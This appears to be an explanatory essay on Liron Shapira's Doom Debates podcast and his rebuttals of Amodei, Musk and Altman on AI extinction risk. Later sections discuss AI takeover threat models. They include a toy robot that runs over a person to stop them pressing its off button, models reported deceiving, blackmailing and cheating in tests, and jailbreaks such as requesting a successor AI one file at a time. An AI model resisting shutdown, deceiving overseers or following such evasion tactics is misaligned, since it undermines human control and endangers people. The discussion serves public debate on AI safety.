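# Liron Shapira's responses to AI lab leaders on Doom Debates

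## The podcast and how its reaction episodes work

*Doom Debates* is a podcast and YouTube channel about the risk that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction. Liron Shapira, a technology entrepreneur, started it in June 2024 and hosts it. In many episodes he debates a guest. In reaction episodes, he plays or quotes someone's public statements and answers them point by point, usually without that person present. The people he criticises include the heads of companies that build the most capable AI systems: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes Claude; Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Elon Musk, who founded xAI, the maker of Grok.

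The stated mission of *Doom Debates*, which Shapira attaches to nearly every episode, is to "raise mainstream awareness of imminent extinction from AGI" and to build institutions for good debate. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any mental work a person can.) In *Rationalist Podcasts Unite!*, a July 2025 conversation with the hosts of another podcast, Shapira cheerfully called the first half of this mission fearmongering. He argued that people feel far less fear than the danger warrants, so somebody has to supply it. Eneasz Brodski, one of the hosts, was uneasy because he had watched people fall into deep depression over AI. He said he might not raise everyone's alarm even if he could do it by snapping his fingers. Shapira replied that a gun usually does more harm to the target than its recoil does to the shooter. This analogy doesn't establish how much harm the warnings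 do to listeners. Shapira made a better point when he said that the first audience for any message of doom contains an unusual number of people who are looking for one.

The reaction episodes follow from the second half of the mission. Shapira said that voters expect presidential candidates to debate and would frown on one who refused, but nobody expects Altman to debate, and he can keep to friendly podcasts. In a reaction episode, Shapira raises the challenges that the friendly interviewer didn't. He put his audience at the time at 30,000 watch hours. By 2 June 2026, the Play Podcasts directory page for *Doom Debates!* listed 167 episodes.

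### What Shapira believes

Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans at nearly every task that takes thought. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers, or humanity, want. Shapira learned to worry about both from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who has argued for two decades that a superintelligence would by default destroy us. Shapira came across his blog posts in 2007, at 20. In 2009 he went to Yudkowsky's house once a week for about eight weeks and sat next to him to keep him writing. The worry seemed distant until the release of ChatGPT made it pressing.

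Shapira says he still agrees with Yudkowsky on "just about everything of import". In show notes on the directory page *Explore every episode of the podcast Doom Debates*, he describes one small idea about general-purpose goals as perhaps his only original contribution to AI safety research. Most of what he says against the labs is Yudkowsky's argument, which he applies to their leaders' latest statements.

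He also belongs to PauseAI, a volunteer organisation that lobbies governments to halt the development of more capable AI, so he already favours an alternative to any company's safety plan. In 2026 he helped recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic and, by Shapira's account, one of its largest shareholders. Shapira announced this on the show and enjoyed the irony.

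P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparably bad outcome. In *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, a June 2026 interview, Shapira put his at 50% by 2050, counting any future with less value than the present as doom. The estimate is subjective, since there is no record of past extinctions to calculate it from. He also put the chance of catastrophe by the early 2030s at about 40%. If both numbers are right, about four-fifths of the risk through 2050 comes by the early 2030s.

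In July 2025 Shapira put his P(doom) at 50% by 2040. In February 2026 he said "about fifty, but it's creeping up", and by June he had moved the deadline back ten years, to 2050, while keeping the number at 50%. He admits that his error bars are very wide, says he would readily change the estimate by tens of percentage points, and considers 12% perfectly sane. He explained that he says 50% partly to distance himself from people who say 0.01%, which he considers indefensible, though rejecting 0.01% doesn't justify 50% in particular.

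Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that such estimates are too unreliable to inform policy. Shapira devoted an August 2024 episode to arguing that they misunderstand probability. His own loose use of the figure somewhat supports their case. Still, most of his complaints about the labs don't depend on the exact number, since a 12% chance of losing everything would also justify them.

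The argument behind the number has three steps, which Shapira (2026) defended against a queue of challengers at LessOnline, a conference in Berkeley, on 6 June. First, he argues that superintelligence is coming soon, by which he means within about ten years, though he would call even 2050 pretty soon. By superintelligence he means AI whose feats would astonish us as a modern city would astonish someone from the year zero. Second, he argues that its makers will not align the first superintelligences, because they train AI by rewarding behaviour that looks right, with little understanding of what goes on inside. An AI can earn those rewards without being aligned, just as a student who has learned to cheat gets the same marks as one who has learned the subject. Third, he argues that even if every such AI faithfully served its owner, many rival powers would race for more intelligence and be tempted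 to strike before their rivals' defences went up. He does not expect the human race to survive that contest.

The objections that day weakened the third step most. Several challengers replied that the first company with an aligned superintelligence would use its lead, even a one-month lead, to stop rivals from catching up, so the contest would never start. Shapira granted that a single aligned AI far ahead of the rest could keep the peace. When one challenger pressed him on whether the leader's advantage would widen, he said he had not thought about it and could go either way. In the interview later that month, he conceded that the first superintelligences might well negotiate a settlement among themselves. He also said that most of his P(doom) now comes from the second step, which makes his dispute with the labs mainly about alignment.

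### From a statement to a verdict

In a reaction episode, Shapira works through a statement in order, pausing to respond. The statement is usually a long one, such as an interview, a lecture or an essay. The format dates to the show's second week, when he responded to an interview with the psychologist Steven Pinker and told listeners he was debating Pinker "in my head".

As he goes, he looks for the crux, the belief that would largely settle the disagreement if either side changed its mind about it. The idea comes from "double crux", a technique in which two people search for such a belief together. It is popular among the rationalists, the online community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing. Because the other person is absent, Shapira has to search on behalf of both sides. To help, he uses a standing list he calls the "doom train", whose stops are the reasons people give for rejecting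 the conclusion that humanity is doomed. One stop is the claim that machines cannot really reason, and another is the claim that great intelligence must bring morality with it.

Shapira then judges a person's claims separately from their conduct in the argument, as he explained in *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*. His object-level criticism addresses whether the claims are true, and his meta-level criticism addresses whether the person argued fairly and carefully and answered the strongest opponents rather than the silliest. He complained that most people mix the two and assume anyone who disagrees with them is an idiot. He also makes a point of naming the people he criticises.

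He sometimes keeps the two ratings separate. In February 2026 he debated Matthew Adelstein, a blogger who had calculated a P(doom) of 2.6%. Shapira was not persuaded and thought the calculation rested on a fallacy, but he praised Adelstein's work as "super high quality and good faith". Episode titles such as "Steven Pinker's Flimsy Arguments for AI Optimism" and "Bret Weinstein Bungles It On AI Extinction", however, combine both ratings in a single insult.

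The episode of 18 July 2024 shows the whole procedure, though its subject doesn't run an AI company. Shapira spent an hour and a half responding to a video about solving the alignment problem by Mike Israetel, a bodybuilder and fitness influencer with more than 600,000 Instagram followers. The longest stretch, about 18 minutes, dealt with the standard division of the problem into outer alignment, which means giving an AI the right goal, and inner alignment, which means getting the trained system to adopt that goal. Shapira said the crux was a possibility Israetel had left out, that alignment is too hard to solve within five to twenty years. Shapira thinks this is more likely than not. If he is right, a discussion of what aligned AI should do for us skips the question of whether we can align it in time. He was warm towards Israetel, crediting him with raising interesting points and bringing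 the subject to a mainstream audience, but thought he was talking past most of the intelligent positions on it.

Israetel later came on the show, and he returned in May 2026 for a second debate of just over two hours. The following month, Shapira said Israetel believes that any sufficiently intelligent agent will discover for practical reasons why morality matters. Shapira called this "cope", but he was now arguing against Israetel's reason for hope, whereas in 2024 he had mostly pointed to a gap.

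### The episodes about AI companies

Most reaction episodes concern academics, investors and commentators. Narayanan was the subject of two within seven weeks in 2024, each longer than an hour. The table lists the two directories' main episodes about AI companies or their leaders, by publication date.

| Date | Subject | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2024 | Listeners' questions, with segments on OpenAI's prospects and on Musk | 1 h 2 min |
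| 11 December 2024 | Reaction to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson on his two years of safety work at OpenAI | 1 h 53 min |
| 18 December 2024 | Debate with Roon, a pseudonymous member of OpenAI's technical staff | 1 h 45 min |
| 27 January 2026 | Livestream of 24 January, with a segment on Amodei at Davos and a pause in AI development | 2 h 9 min |
| 4 February 2026 | Reaction to Amodei's essay "The Adolescence of Technology" | 1 h 15 min |
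| 14 February 2026 | Reaction to an interview in which Musk discussed living with AI that outthinks us | 10 min |
| 17 February 2026 | Reading of Shapira's own essay "The Facade of AI Safety Will Crumble" | 9 min |
| 5 March 2026 | Livestream, with a segment on Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon | 2 h 19 min |
| 2 May 2026 | Livestream of 1 May, with a segment on Anthropic as an investment | 1 h 32 min |
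| 23 May 2026 | Livestream of 22 May, with a segment on Anthropic's hiring of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy | 2 h 21 min |

In a 2025 episode, Shapira also reacted to a talk by Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, about how Shear's start-up Softmax approaches alignment. Shapira's notes on it are on the Swedish podcast site brapodd.se. In another episode, in mid-2026, he talked with Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, about her public quarrels with Anthropic and several of its people, including Amodei.

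The livestreams make the table look more substantial than it is. Shapira titled the 22 May livestream with a warning that Anthropic's new hire "should WORRY you", but he spent only about two minutes on the hiring. Only two episodes in the table are full reactions to the sitting head of an AI company, and together they last 85 minutes.

Neither of them concerns Altman. The directories cover the second half of 2024 and November 2025 to early June 2026, and they list no episode mainly about a statement of his. Shapira discusses him in passing. The Aaronson episode includes three minutes on Aaronson's opinion of Altman. In March 2026, Shapira spent two minutes on a parallel between Altman and the Manhattan Project at the journalist Claire Berlinski's online symposium. In April, after an attack on Altman's property, Shapira held debates on whether Yudkowsky and people like him had been calling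 for violence; Apple Podcasts has his notes for the one with the engineer John Alioto. The attack prompted those debates, but Altman was not their target. Shapira's complaint about friendly podcasts is more pointed, but it concerns where Altman speaks, not what he says.

### The missing opponent

The obvious weakness of a reaction episode is that its target cannot answer. Shapira decides which passages matter and what they mean, and if he misreads one, nobody present has a reason to correct him. He also has as much time as he wants to work out his counterarguments, which he doesn't have in a live debate. After debating the economist Robin Hanson in July 2024, he recorded a 71-minute follow-up with what he called "new & better counterarguments" than he had made in the debate.

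Shapira did have a guest for the episode on Amodei's essay: Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at MIRI and puts his own P(doom) at 75%. Shapira invited him because he agreed with nearly everything Stewart had written about the essay. To his credit, Shapira asked for the "rosy take" on it, and Stewart gave one, though he was a critic imagining what a defender might say.

In a live debate, Keith Duggar won a concession that Shapira had not made when reacting to a video of him. Duggar co-hosts *Machine Learning Street Talk*, a technical podcast, and on 18 September 2024 Shapira published a two-hour reaction to a video in which Duggar and his co-host discussed whether OpenAI's model o1 could reason. Three weeks later Duggar came on the show. They argued over whether language models are Turing machines (idealised computers with unlimited memory) or something more restricted, and 19 minutes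 in Shapira conceded a point, which he marked in the episode's chapter list with an exclamation mark.

Others have accepted the invitation. The chemist Lee Cronin and Roon, who both featured in a September 2024 episode about Shapira's online quarrels, debated him before the end of that year. Shear gave him an interview at the 2025 launch party for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The YouTuber David Shapiro answered a reaction with his own video, and Shapira reacted to that video.

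The people with the most power over AI have mostly stayed off the podcast. The two directories list no current head of Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI as a guest. In June 2026 Shapira accused Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of deliberately avoiding one-on-one debates. The closest thing to a reply from inside one of those companies is the debate with Roon, who uses a pseudonym and does not speak for OpenAI.

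## The charge that lab leaders admit the danger and race anyway

Shapira stated his main charge against the AI companies in the notes to an April 2026 episode, carried by Play Podcasts. He wrote that the companies admit to being "on the path to superintelligence they don't know how to control", and that this implies we are all about to die. That conclusion overstates his own view, since he puts P(doom) at 50%, but the charge doesn't depend on it. The leaders say that superintelligence may be a few years away and could be catastrophic. They concede that nobody yet knows how to control it reliably, but they build it anyway. Shapira infers that they are behaving recklessly. In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, his 2026 conversation with Holly Elmore of PauseAI, he called the companies "one of the biggest enemies", because a halt would be fairly easy to arrange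 if they backed it.

### What the leaders have said

The best-known admission is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in May 2023: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, all signed it. The statement gives no probability or date and commits nobody to any action, which helps explain why competitors were all able to sign it. Musk signed a different document that spring, an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and unveiled xAI in July.

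Altman had gone further in February 2015, when he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He co-founded OpenAI that December. In August 2026, Google DeepMind's chief AI officer also acknowledged the danger, putting the odds of AI wiping out the human race at "not zero", according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out* (2026).

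Altman wrote in September 2024 that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days", or roughly a decade. In his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology", Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be one to two years away, though it could take considerably longer.

The admissions about control are the most damaging. When OpenAI set up a team in July 2023 to work on aligning superintelligence, it said it had no solution for steering or controlling such a system. Amodei wrote in April 2025 that AI developers do not understand how the systems they build work, and that this was essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. So the leaders have said what Shapira claims they said. Whether they are reckless is harder to settle, because that depends on what would happen if they stopped.

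### The missing mood

Shapira first criticized the tone of Amodei's essay. He uses the term "missing mood" for when a speaker concedes an enormous danger but doesn't sound like someone facing it. Shapira pointed out that Amodei expects superintelligence within a couple of years, yet the essay never conveys "Oh my God, we better not screw this up." He said the essay will look like a joke if we are all dead in two years. His guest, Harlan Stewart of MIRI, thought Amodei only indirectly acknowledged that the companies lack the techniques to control what they are building.

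The essay is more alarmed than this suggests. Amodei writes that humanity needs to wake up, and that a national security adviser would have to regard a sudden "country of geniuses" in a data centre as perhaps the gravest threat in a century. He also thinks our odds are good if we act decisively, and he treats losing control of AI as one danger among several, alongside terrorism, dictatorship and mass unemployment. Readers who think loss of control is by far the greatest danger will find the essay oddly calm. Stewart read it charitably, saying that most people will take away only the broadest message, that AI keeps getting more powerful and could end very badly, and that this message is correct. Shapira softened his view during the episode. Seven minutes in, he said the mood was "completely missing", and by the end he said it was "mostly missing, but it's not completely missing".

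Shapira's argument about probabilities was weaker. He found it weird that Amodei didn't allow even a couple of per cent for doom, and in his closing remarks he said Amodei put P(doom) below 2%, before admitting that he was putting words in Amodei's mouth. But at an Axios event in Washington in September 2025, Amodei had put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, and in 2023 he had given a range of 10% to 25% for a civilisation-scale catastrophe. These outcomes needn't involve extinction, but Shapira's own 50% covers any future with less value than the present, so the two men may be estimating something similar. Amodei's 25% is half of Shapira's figure and more than ten times the one Shapira attributed to him.

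The correction makes Amodei look worse and gives Shapira a stronger argument than the one he made. Someone who put the risk of disaster at 2% might build AI with a fairly clear conscience, but Amodei puts it at 25%. No regulator would allow those odds for a bridge or a vaccine, and he owes everyone an extraordinary justification for accepting them. The complaint about tone is also stronger, because Amodei's essay conveys much less of that risk than he did on stage.

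### Labels and strawmen

Shapira and Stewart also accused Amodei of misrepresenting people like them. Stewart said the essay defines "doomerism" as the belief that doom is inevitable. He argued that the real question is whether the risk is high enough to justify changing course, and said that if he thought doom was inevitable, he would just be relaxing. Shapira added that people like him are screaming because they think humanity can still reach the off button.

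This is a fair account of what they believe, but Amodei had some basis for calling them fatalistic. On April Fools' Day 2022, Yudkowsky published a half-joking announcement that MIRI's new strategy was to help humanity die with dignity, since it was not going to survive. The mission of *Doom Debates* refers to "imminent extinction" without qualification. In the same episode where he objected to the inevitability charge, Shapira said he expected to see miraculous feats from AI "assuming I'm alive, which I won't be". Someone who took him at his word could easily conclude that he considered doom certain.

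The word "quasi-religious" offended Shapira most. He said Amodei knows the strongest version of the argument because he had long conversations with Yudkowsky and others from MIRI in 2014, and knows that they are among the least religious people he could meet. Shapira called it "a really low blow" for Amodei not to say which doomers he meant, since this let him discredit the silly ones and dismiss the serious ones along with them.

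Amodei's text is more careful than that. He says that many people have thought soberly about AI risk for years, and he applies the religious comparison to the "least sensible voices", who he thinks rose to prominence in 2023 and 2024, often through sensationalist social media accounts. However, he names nobody in either group, and Stewart was right that this leaves no one able to defend themselves. Readers can't tell where Amodei would put MIRI, though Doom Debates might be more likely to fall in the second group because Shapira admits to fearmongering. Altman was blunter in a clip that Shapira played, calling Yudkowsky "a little bit of a prophet of doom" and saying he wasn't close enough to the technology.

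The two sides mostly agree, without noticing it, on the claim that doom is a self-fulfilling prophecy. Amodei applies the phrase to the belief that doom is inevitable. Stewart accepted that this belief would be self-fulfilling, since people who held it would do nothing, and objected only that his side doesn't hold it. Shapira answered a much broader claim, that merely talking about doom brings it about. He attributed this claim to the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach and to Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, and answered it with his recoil analogy again, this time using a cannon. Stewart added that believing in a solution to alignment doesn't produce one, because alignment is a technical problem.

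Neither of them considered a better version of the objection. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else, because he got many people interested in it, helped DeepMind find funding and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly needling a critic, but if he was even partly right, the early warnings about superintelligence backfired by drawing in some of the people now racing to build it.

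Shapira still judged Amodei fairly mildly. He said Amodei falls short of the leader humanity needs but is far from the worst at the major labs, and is better than Altman or Mark Zuckerberg of Meta.

### Musk's plan for living with AI

Musk concedes more than any of the other lab leaders. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Stripe co-founder John Collison that AI might exceed the sum of all human intelligence in five or six years, and that if the trend continued, the human share of total intelligence would at some point fall below 1%. He called it "foolish to assume" that humans could keep control of something so much more intelligent.

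Shapira published a ten-minute reaction on 14 February. In his notes on Play Podcasts, he calls the remark a stunning admission and says that humans will "soon" have only 1% of all intelligence. Musk said "at some point", but the difference is smaller than it looks. When AI matches the human total, humans hold half of all intelligence, and their share falls to 1% once AI has grown 99-fold from there. If AI doubled every year, that would take less than seven years, so Musk's forecast would put the 1% mark around 2038.

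Musk doesn't expect humans to stay in charge, so he relies on giving AI the right values. He argues that an AI that truly adopted xAI's mission of understanding the universe would be curious about everything, including humanity's future, and would keep us around because we are more interesting than rocks. He would also never make an AI lie, because he thinks doing so could drive it insane, and he wants tools for tracing a bad decision to its origin inside the system.

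Shapira called this plan "dangerously flimsy". Patel had already pointed out several of its flaws to Musk. He said that humans try to understand the universe too, yet we haven't expanded the chimpanzees' territory. Musk replied that we have given them protected zones. That isn't much of a future for humans to look forward to. Patel then asked why an AI wouldn't turn us into something more interesting. Musk answered that wiping out humanity would yield only a minuscule number of extra robots and would lose all the information in how we might develop. This was his best argument, because an AI with the resources of a solar system would probably need only a tiny fraction of them to spare us. But it only helps if the AI already cares about that information, and Musk admitted that he couldn't promise Grok would follow its mission, though he said trying was better than not trying.

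In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Musk's basic error is to compare humans only with rocks or identical robots. An AI seeking the most interesting universe would compare us with everything else it could make from the same resources, including robots that differ from one another. Mowshowitz also quoted Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who said that hoping AI finds us worth keeping is not our only chance, because governments could agree to ban superintelligence.

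Musk has sometimes sounded as if he expects to watch what happens with AI rather than shape it. Fortune (2025) reported that at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, he said AI would "most likely" be good for humanity, and that he would want to be there to see it even if it wasn't.

Anthropic talks about control very differently from Musk. In its published constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants its AI to think and behave, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine human oversight of AI. But Shapira's charge is that the labs don't know how to get the behavior they want, and on that point Musk's pessimism counts for more than Anthropic's good intentions.

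### "Someone worse would build it"

The leaders' best reply is to admit the danger and the racing but deny that they are reckless. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic calls its strategy a calculated bet. It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who care about safety should be at the frontier rather than leaving it to those who care less. Amodei adds in his essay that if one company doesn't build it, others will do so nearly as fast, and that if the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. If he thought, for example, that the risk was 25% with Anthropic in the race and 30% without it, he could consistently admit the danger and build the technology.

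Shapira calls his answer "rock and a hard place". Slowing down AI is the rock, which he agreed is a terrible option, and building it is the hard place. He argued that pointing out how bad one option is doesn't justify the other. We have to choose the less bad one, which he thinks is slowing down, and he suspects that Amodei knows it. He also granted that humanity may be unable to hold off superintelligence forever, any more than it could have held off fire, but said that "eventually" could mean a hundred years. In his view, getting ten or twenty years instead of two might give alignment research time to catch up.

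Shapira is talking about everyone slowing down together, while the leaders' reply is mainly about one company stopping alone. Both could be right, since Anthropic's departure might achieve little and a joint halt a great deal. That would leave a narrower charge that is, if anything, harder to answer. A company that says it races only because others would race without it should be campaigning loudly for everyone to stop. Shapira noted that Amodei has said he would slow down if he could do it together with Hassabis and the others, yet the essay dismisses a pause as untenable.

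The history of the industry also counts against the reply. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. They then founded OpenAI. Amodei and several colleagues later left, partly over safety, and started Anthropic in 2021. Musk, who had also fallen out with OpenAI, launched xAI in 2023. Each time, people who didn't trust the existing developers added another one, so the argument that someone worse would build it has mostly produced more developers. This doesn't show that Anthropic would do any good by quitting now, and its presence may have made its rivals more careful.

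### Is Shapira too lenient?

Elmore thinks the reply is worthless. She calls it the "Anthropic defense", after the Nuremberg defense of following orders, and sums it up as "I had to because of the counterfactual." She thinks the people who use it can make up whatever counterfactual they need. She told Shapira that they used to say China would build superintelligence if they didn't, but that Anthropic carried on as before when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping came away from talks saying they would probably work together on guardrails. She is too dismissive of counterfactuals in general, because judging an action requires some idea of what would have happened otherwise. Her complaint that Anthropic didn't reconsider when the facts appeared to change is stronger, though talk of guardrails is much less than a treaty.

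She says, "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic." As a thought experiment, she has also proposed that an international court might one day use a law written after the fact to try people for building superintelligence, as the Nuremberg tribunal did for crimes against humanity. When Shapira pressed her on whether she would send today's employees to prison, she called their work criminally irresponsible but said that what was just and what was strategic might differ.

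Shapira has partly come to agree with her, and credits her with helping to persuade him that former allies who joined the labs are, for now, on the other side. But he still thinks people inside the labs can be useful. In a November 2025 episode with Michael Ellsberg, whose father Daniel leaked the Pentagon Papers, Shapira endorsed a moral code under which lab employees have a duty to warn the public if they see internal estimates of danger far above what their chief executive admits. In the episode on Amodei's essay, he invited Anthropic's staff to leak him the essays Amodei writes for internal readers.

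Shapira then asked Elmore to make the case against him, and began it himself. He uses Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and has praised it enthusiastically on the show. In March 2026 he claimed it had raised his productivity by 700%. He also owns AI stocks, including Google. He expects what he calls an Icarus graph, in which the economy rises higher and higher before it plunges "down into hell", and he intends to profit during the rise.

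Elmore was gentler than her reputation suggests. She admitted that she sometimes uses language models, though never to write for her, and said his programme is mostly interviews, not hype. But she called the investments "playing with fire" and thought it morally corrupting to have a stake in the bad future. She counted him among the people who put P(doom) very high and then never quite act on it.

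That is close to what he says about Amodei. The obvious difference is that Shapira's shares give him no control over Google, and selling them would not delay superintelligence. But this defence depends on what would happen if he acted differently, and Shapira is willing to use such defences for others. Earlier in the same conversation, when Elmore attacked Mowshowitz for enthusing about Anthropic's models while warning about them, Shapira asked her to consider what would happen if Mowshowitz didn't exist. If he can ask that about Mowshowitz, he can't rule out the same question for Amodei, so he has to show that Amodei's answer to it is wrong.

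## His answer to Amodei's technical reasons for hope

Anthropic's bet on building powerful AI makes sense only if a careful developer can keep such AI under control. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that this is hard but feasible, a position between two extremes. He rejects the view that AI will only ever do what its makers train it to do, which would make fearing it like fearing a murderous robot vacuum cleaner. He points out that AI companies have already caught their models deceiving, blackmailing and cheating in tests. He spends more effort on the opposite view, that powerful AI will inevitably seek power over humans.

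As Amodei describes their argument, a company trains a model on a huge variety of tasks, such as writing an app or designing a drug. Gaining power helps with nearly all of them, so the model learns that power is useful, applies that lesson in the real world and takes control from us. Amodei calls this a "vague conceptual argument" that people mistake for definitive proof. He thinks people who don't build AI every day badly underestimate how often a neat story about it turns out to be wrong.

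Amodei disputes the hidden assumption that a model pursues a single narrow goal and picks whatever actions best achieve it. Anthropic's researchers have found that a model picks up a wide range of humanlike motivations, or "personas", from the human writing it first trains on, and Amodei says later training mostly selects among these. Later training can also teach a model how to go about a task, so it needn't work out its methods from the goal alone.

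Amodei still accepts a milder version of the worry, that models behave strangely for many reasons and some of this behaviour will be persistent and destructive. For example, a model might absorb science-fiction stories about AI rebellion, or decide that humans deserve extermination for how they treat animals. He calls misalignment a real risk but denies that anyone can show from first principles that it is inevitable, or even probable.

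### Theory and hands-on experience

Harlan Stewart, Shapira's guest for the episode on the essay, objected to the word "proof". Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so anyone who predicts how one will behave, including Amodei, needs a theory to extrapolate from what we have seen. Stewart found it strange to fault such a theory for not being proof. He is right that an argument can justify a great deal of caution even if it falls well short of proof. But Amodei also denies that the argument makes misalignment probable, and Stewart's point doesn't address that.

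Shapira responded to the claim about experience by saying that he and Yudkowsky have also watched AI closely for years. They predict what each generation will do and then find out whether they were right, so they get feedback from reality much as Amodei does. He would give Amodei only "an extra point" for building the systems. He considered Altman's remark that Yudkowsky wasn't close enough to the technology a ruder version of the same argument. Stewart added that Amodei should share anything he had learned from experience that refutes the theory.

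Outsiders do get feedback, but less than a company does, because they see finished models while the company also sees failed training runs and half-trained versions. Amodei's record also counts for something. In *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly*, a February 2026 interview with the safety researcher Steven Byrnes, Shapira acknowledged this when he called Amodei one of the best living predictors of AI's trajectory. But those predictions were mostly about how capable AI would become, and a good record on capability doesn't establish that he is right about whether AI will stay obedient.

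### Why the work itself might be dangerous

Shapira mainly objects that Amodei answers an argument about training, when the core argument is about the work an AI has to do. He argues that an AI good at making money for a company will also know what it would take to get all the money in the world, including dirty tricks. Training can give it a pleasant personality, but it will still know that the tricks exist and work.

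This relies on two ideas. Consequentialist reasoning is choosing actions by how likely they are to produce a given outcome. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that the same intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and gaining resources and power, serve most goals. Shapira regards instrumental convergence as a fact about plans that any sufficiently good planner will discover. He calls the study of such facts "intellidynamics", by analogy with thermodynamics, which describes what heat engines do regardless of their design. MIRI's older name for much the same subject is "agent foundations".

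Shapira illustrated the point to Byrnes with a toy model by the investor Jaan Tallinn. A robot on a grid has to move boxes to a finish line while a person holds a stop button. The robot searches for the sequence of moves with the highest score, and it has no personality and learns nothing. Running the person over raises the score. If a plan works 90% of the time without interference and there is a 20% chance that the person presses the button, the robot succeeds 72% of the time when it leaves the person alone and 90% when it runs them over first.

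The result depends on a score that gives no weight to the person's life. If the designer deducts enough points for running someone over, the same search will avoid doing so. The toy model therefore shows that decency has to come from the goal rather than from planning. Shapira and Amodei disagree about whether training can put it there.

Roon, the pseudonymous OpenAI employee, raised a related objection in his December 2024 debate with Shapira, which also ran on The Cognitive Revolution as *roon's Heroic Duty*. He asked why Shapira doesn't run scams, given that money is useful for almost everything. He answered that a person's background makes some plans very unlikely, and that we should think about models in the same way. In the episode on Amodei's essay, Shapira allowed that a personality might steer an AI away from such plans, but insisted that this means steering it off the default path,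 since the most effective plans involve grabbing resources.

### One goal or many

Shapira's argument about the number of goals is sound. He said that in chess you can give 100 points to every position in which the enemy king is in checkmate and minus 100 to every position in which yours is. These scores cover a vast number of final positions, but winning is still one goal. A goal is a set of states that an agent prefers, so an AI that wants a hundred things can still rank plans by how much of the mixture they deliver. Stewart said that the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about an AI that wants only paperclips, has one goal because that makes it easier to think about.

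But if any mixture of preferences counts as a goal, so does one that includes following instructions and letting people switch the AI off. An AI with that goal could be perfectly consistent and harmless. The chess example therefore removes one of Amodei's reasons for hope but doesn't give a reason for fear. It also doesn't address his remark that training can teach a model how to work as well as what to achieve.

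Shapira suggested that an AI that didn't pursue its goals single-mindedly might resemble Musk taking an hour off to watch a cartoon when he could be opening another data centre. Stewart agreed that such minds can exist, but said the companies want AI that gets results and aren't trying to automate watching cartoons. Amodei himself expects a "country of geniuses" with a fairly good shot at taking over the world if it chose to.

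### The engine and its driver

Shapira uses the term "goal engine" for the part of a capable AI that turns any goal into an effective plan, whatever personality directs it. He compares the AI to a car, with the personality as the driver. He accuses Amodei of "psychoanalyzing the AI", by which he means studying the driver while the companies build ever more powerful engines.

He expects AI to develop such an engine for the same reason that computers became general-purpose. Engineers wired early video games such as *Pong* to play only one game, but today very different devices use similar general-purpose chips, because a chip that can run any program is cheap to reuse. His better argument is that an AI competing with somebody has to predict what they will do, so it has to work out the best plan for a goal it doesn't share. It therefore needs to be able to plan for any goal, including goals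 its own character would reject.

This shows that the ability must be there, but it doesn't show that anyone can extract it. A detective can work out how a burglar would enter a house without having a separate burglary module that someone could extract.

Shapira thinks an AI's good character would be easy to remove. Even a superhuman AI with a perfect character, he said, would be a few lines of code away from one that annihilates humanity, since somebody could reverse its personality or switch off the part that refuses requests. He recalled that people once took comfort in chatbots only answering questions. He told them that a little extra code would turn a good enough chatbot into an agent that acts on its own answers, and he regards Claude Code as proof of this.

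The precedent is good, but it concerns code that people wrap around a model. A model's character and abilities are both in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, so nobody can remove the character by editing a line of code. Roon said that turning one of Meta's freely downloadable models towards building bioweapons would probably take a lot of computing power. Stewart gave better evidence for Shapira's side, noting that users already "jailbreak" models, getting them to drop their personas with cleverly worded requests and no retraining.

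### Successors without the character

Shapira thinks people neglect that an AI can write another AI. He asks whether an AI's character survives when it modifies itself or builds a successor, a question he calls reflective stability, an idea he credits to Yudkowsky. If Claude became superintelligent and stayed friendly, a user could ask it for a ten-megabyte script that would grow into an AI as smart as Claude. Shapira thinks Claude could probably write the script, and that the new AI probably wouldn't inherit Claude's personality. If Claude saw the danger and refused, the user could ask for one file at a time, or pretend to need help with a textbook.

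Stewart only partly agreed. He would happily create a version of himself that didn't crave sugar, and he saw no reason an AI wouldn't shed its own conflicting desires. But he expected a sufficiently capable AI to solve the alignment problem and avoid building anything that seriously conflicts with its values. He said what matters is what those values really are. This is a large concession from someone who puts P(doom) at 75%, because it brings the argument back to whether training can instil good values.

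The example of the user who asks for one file at a time is harder to dismiss, since an AI with excellent values can still be fooled. Amodei also can't treat successor AIs as a remote worry, because he writes that AI may be only one to two years from building its own next generation without human help.

### Do ability and character come apart?

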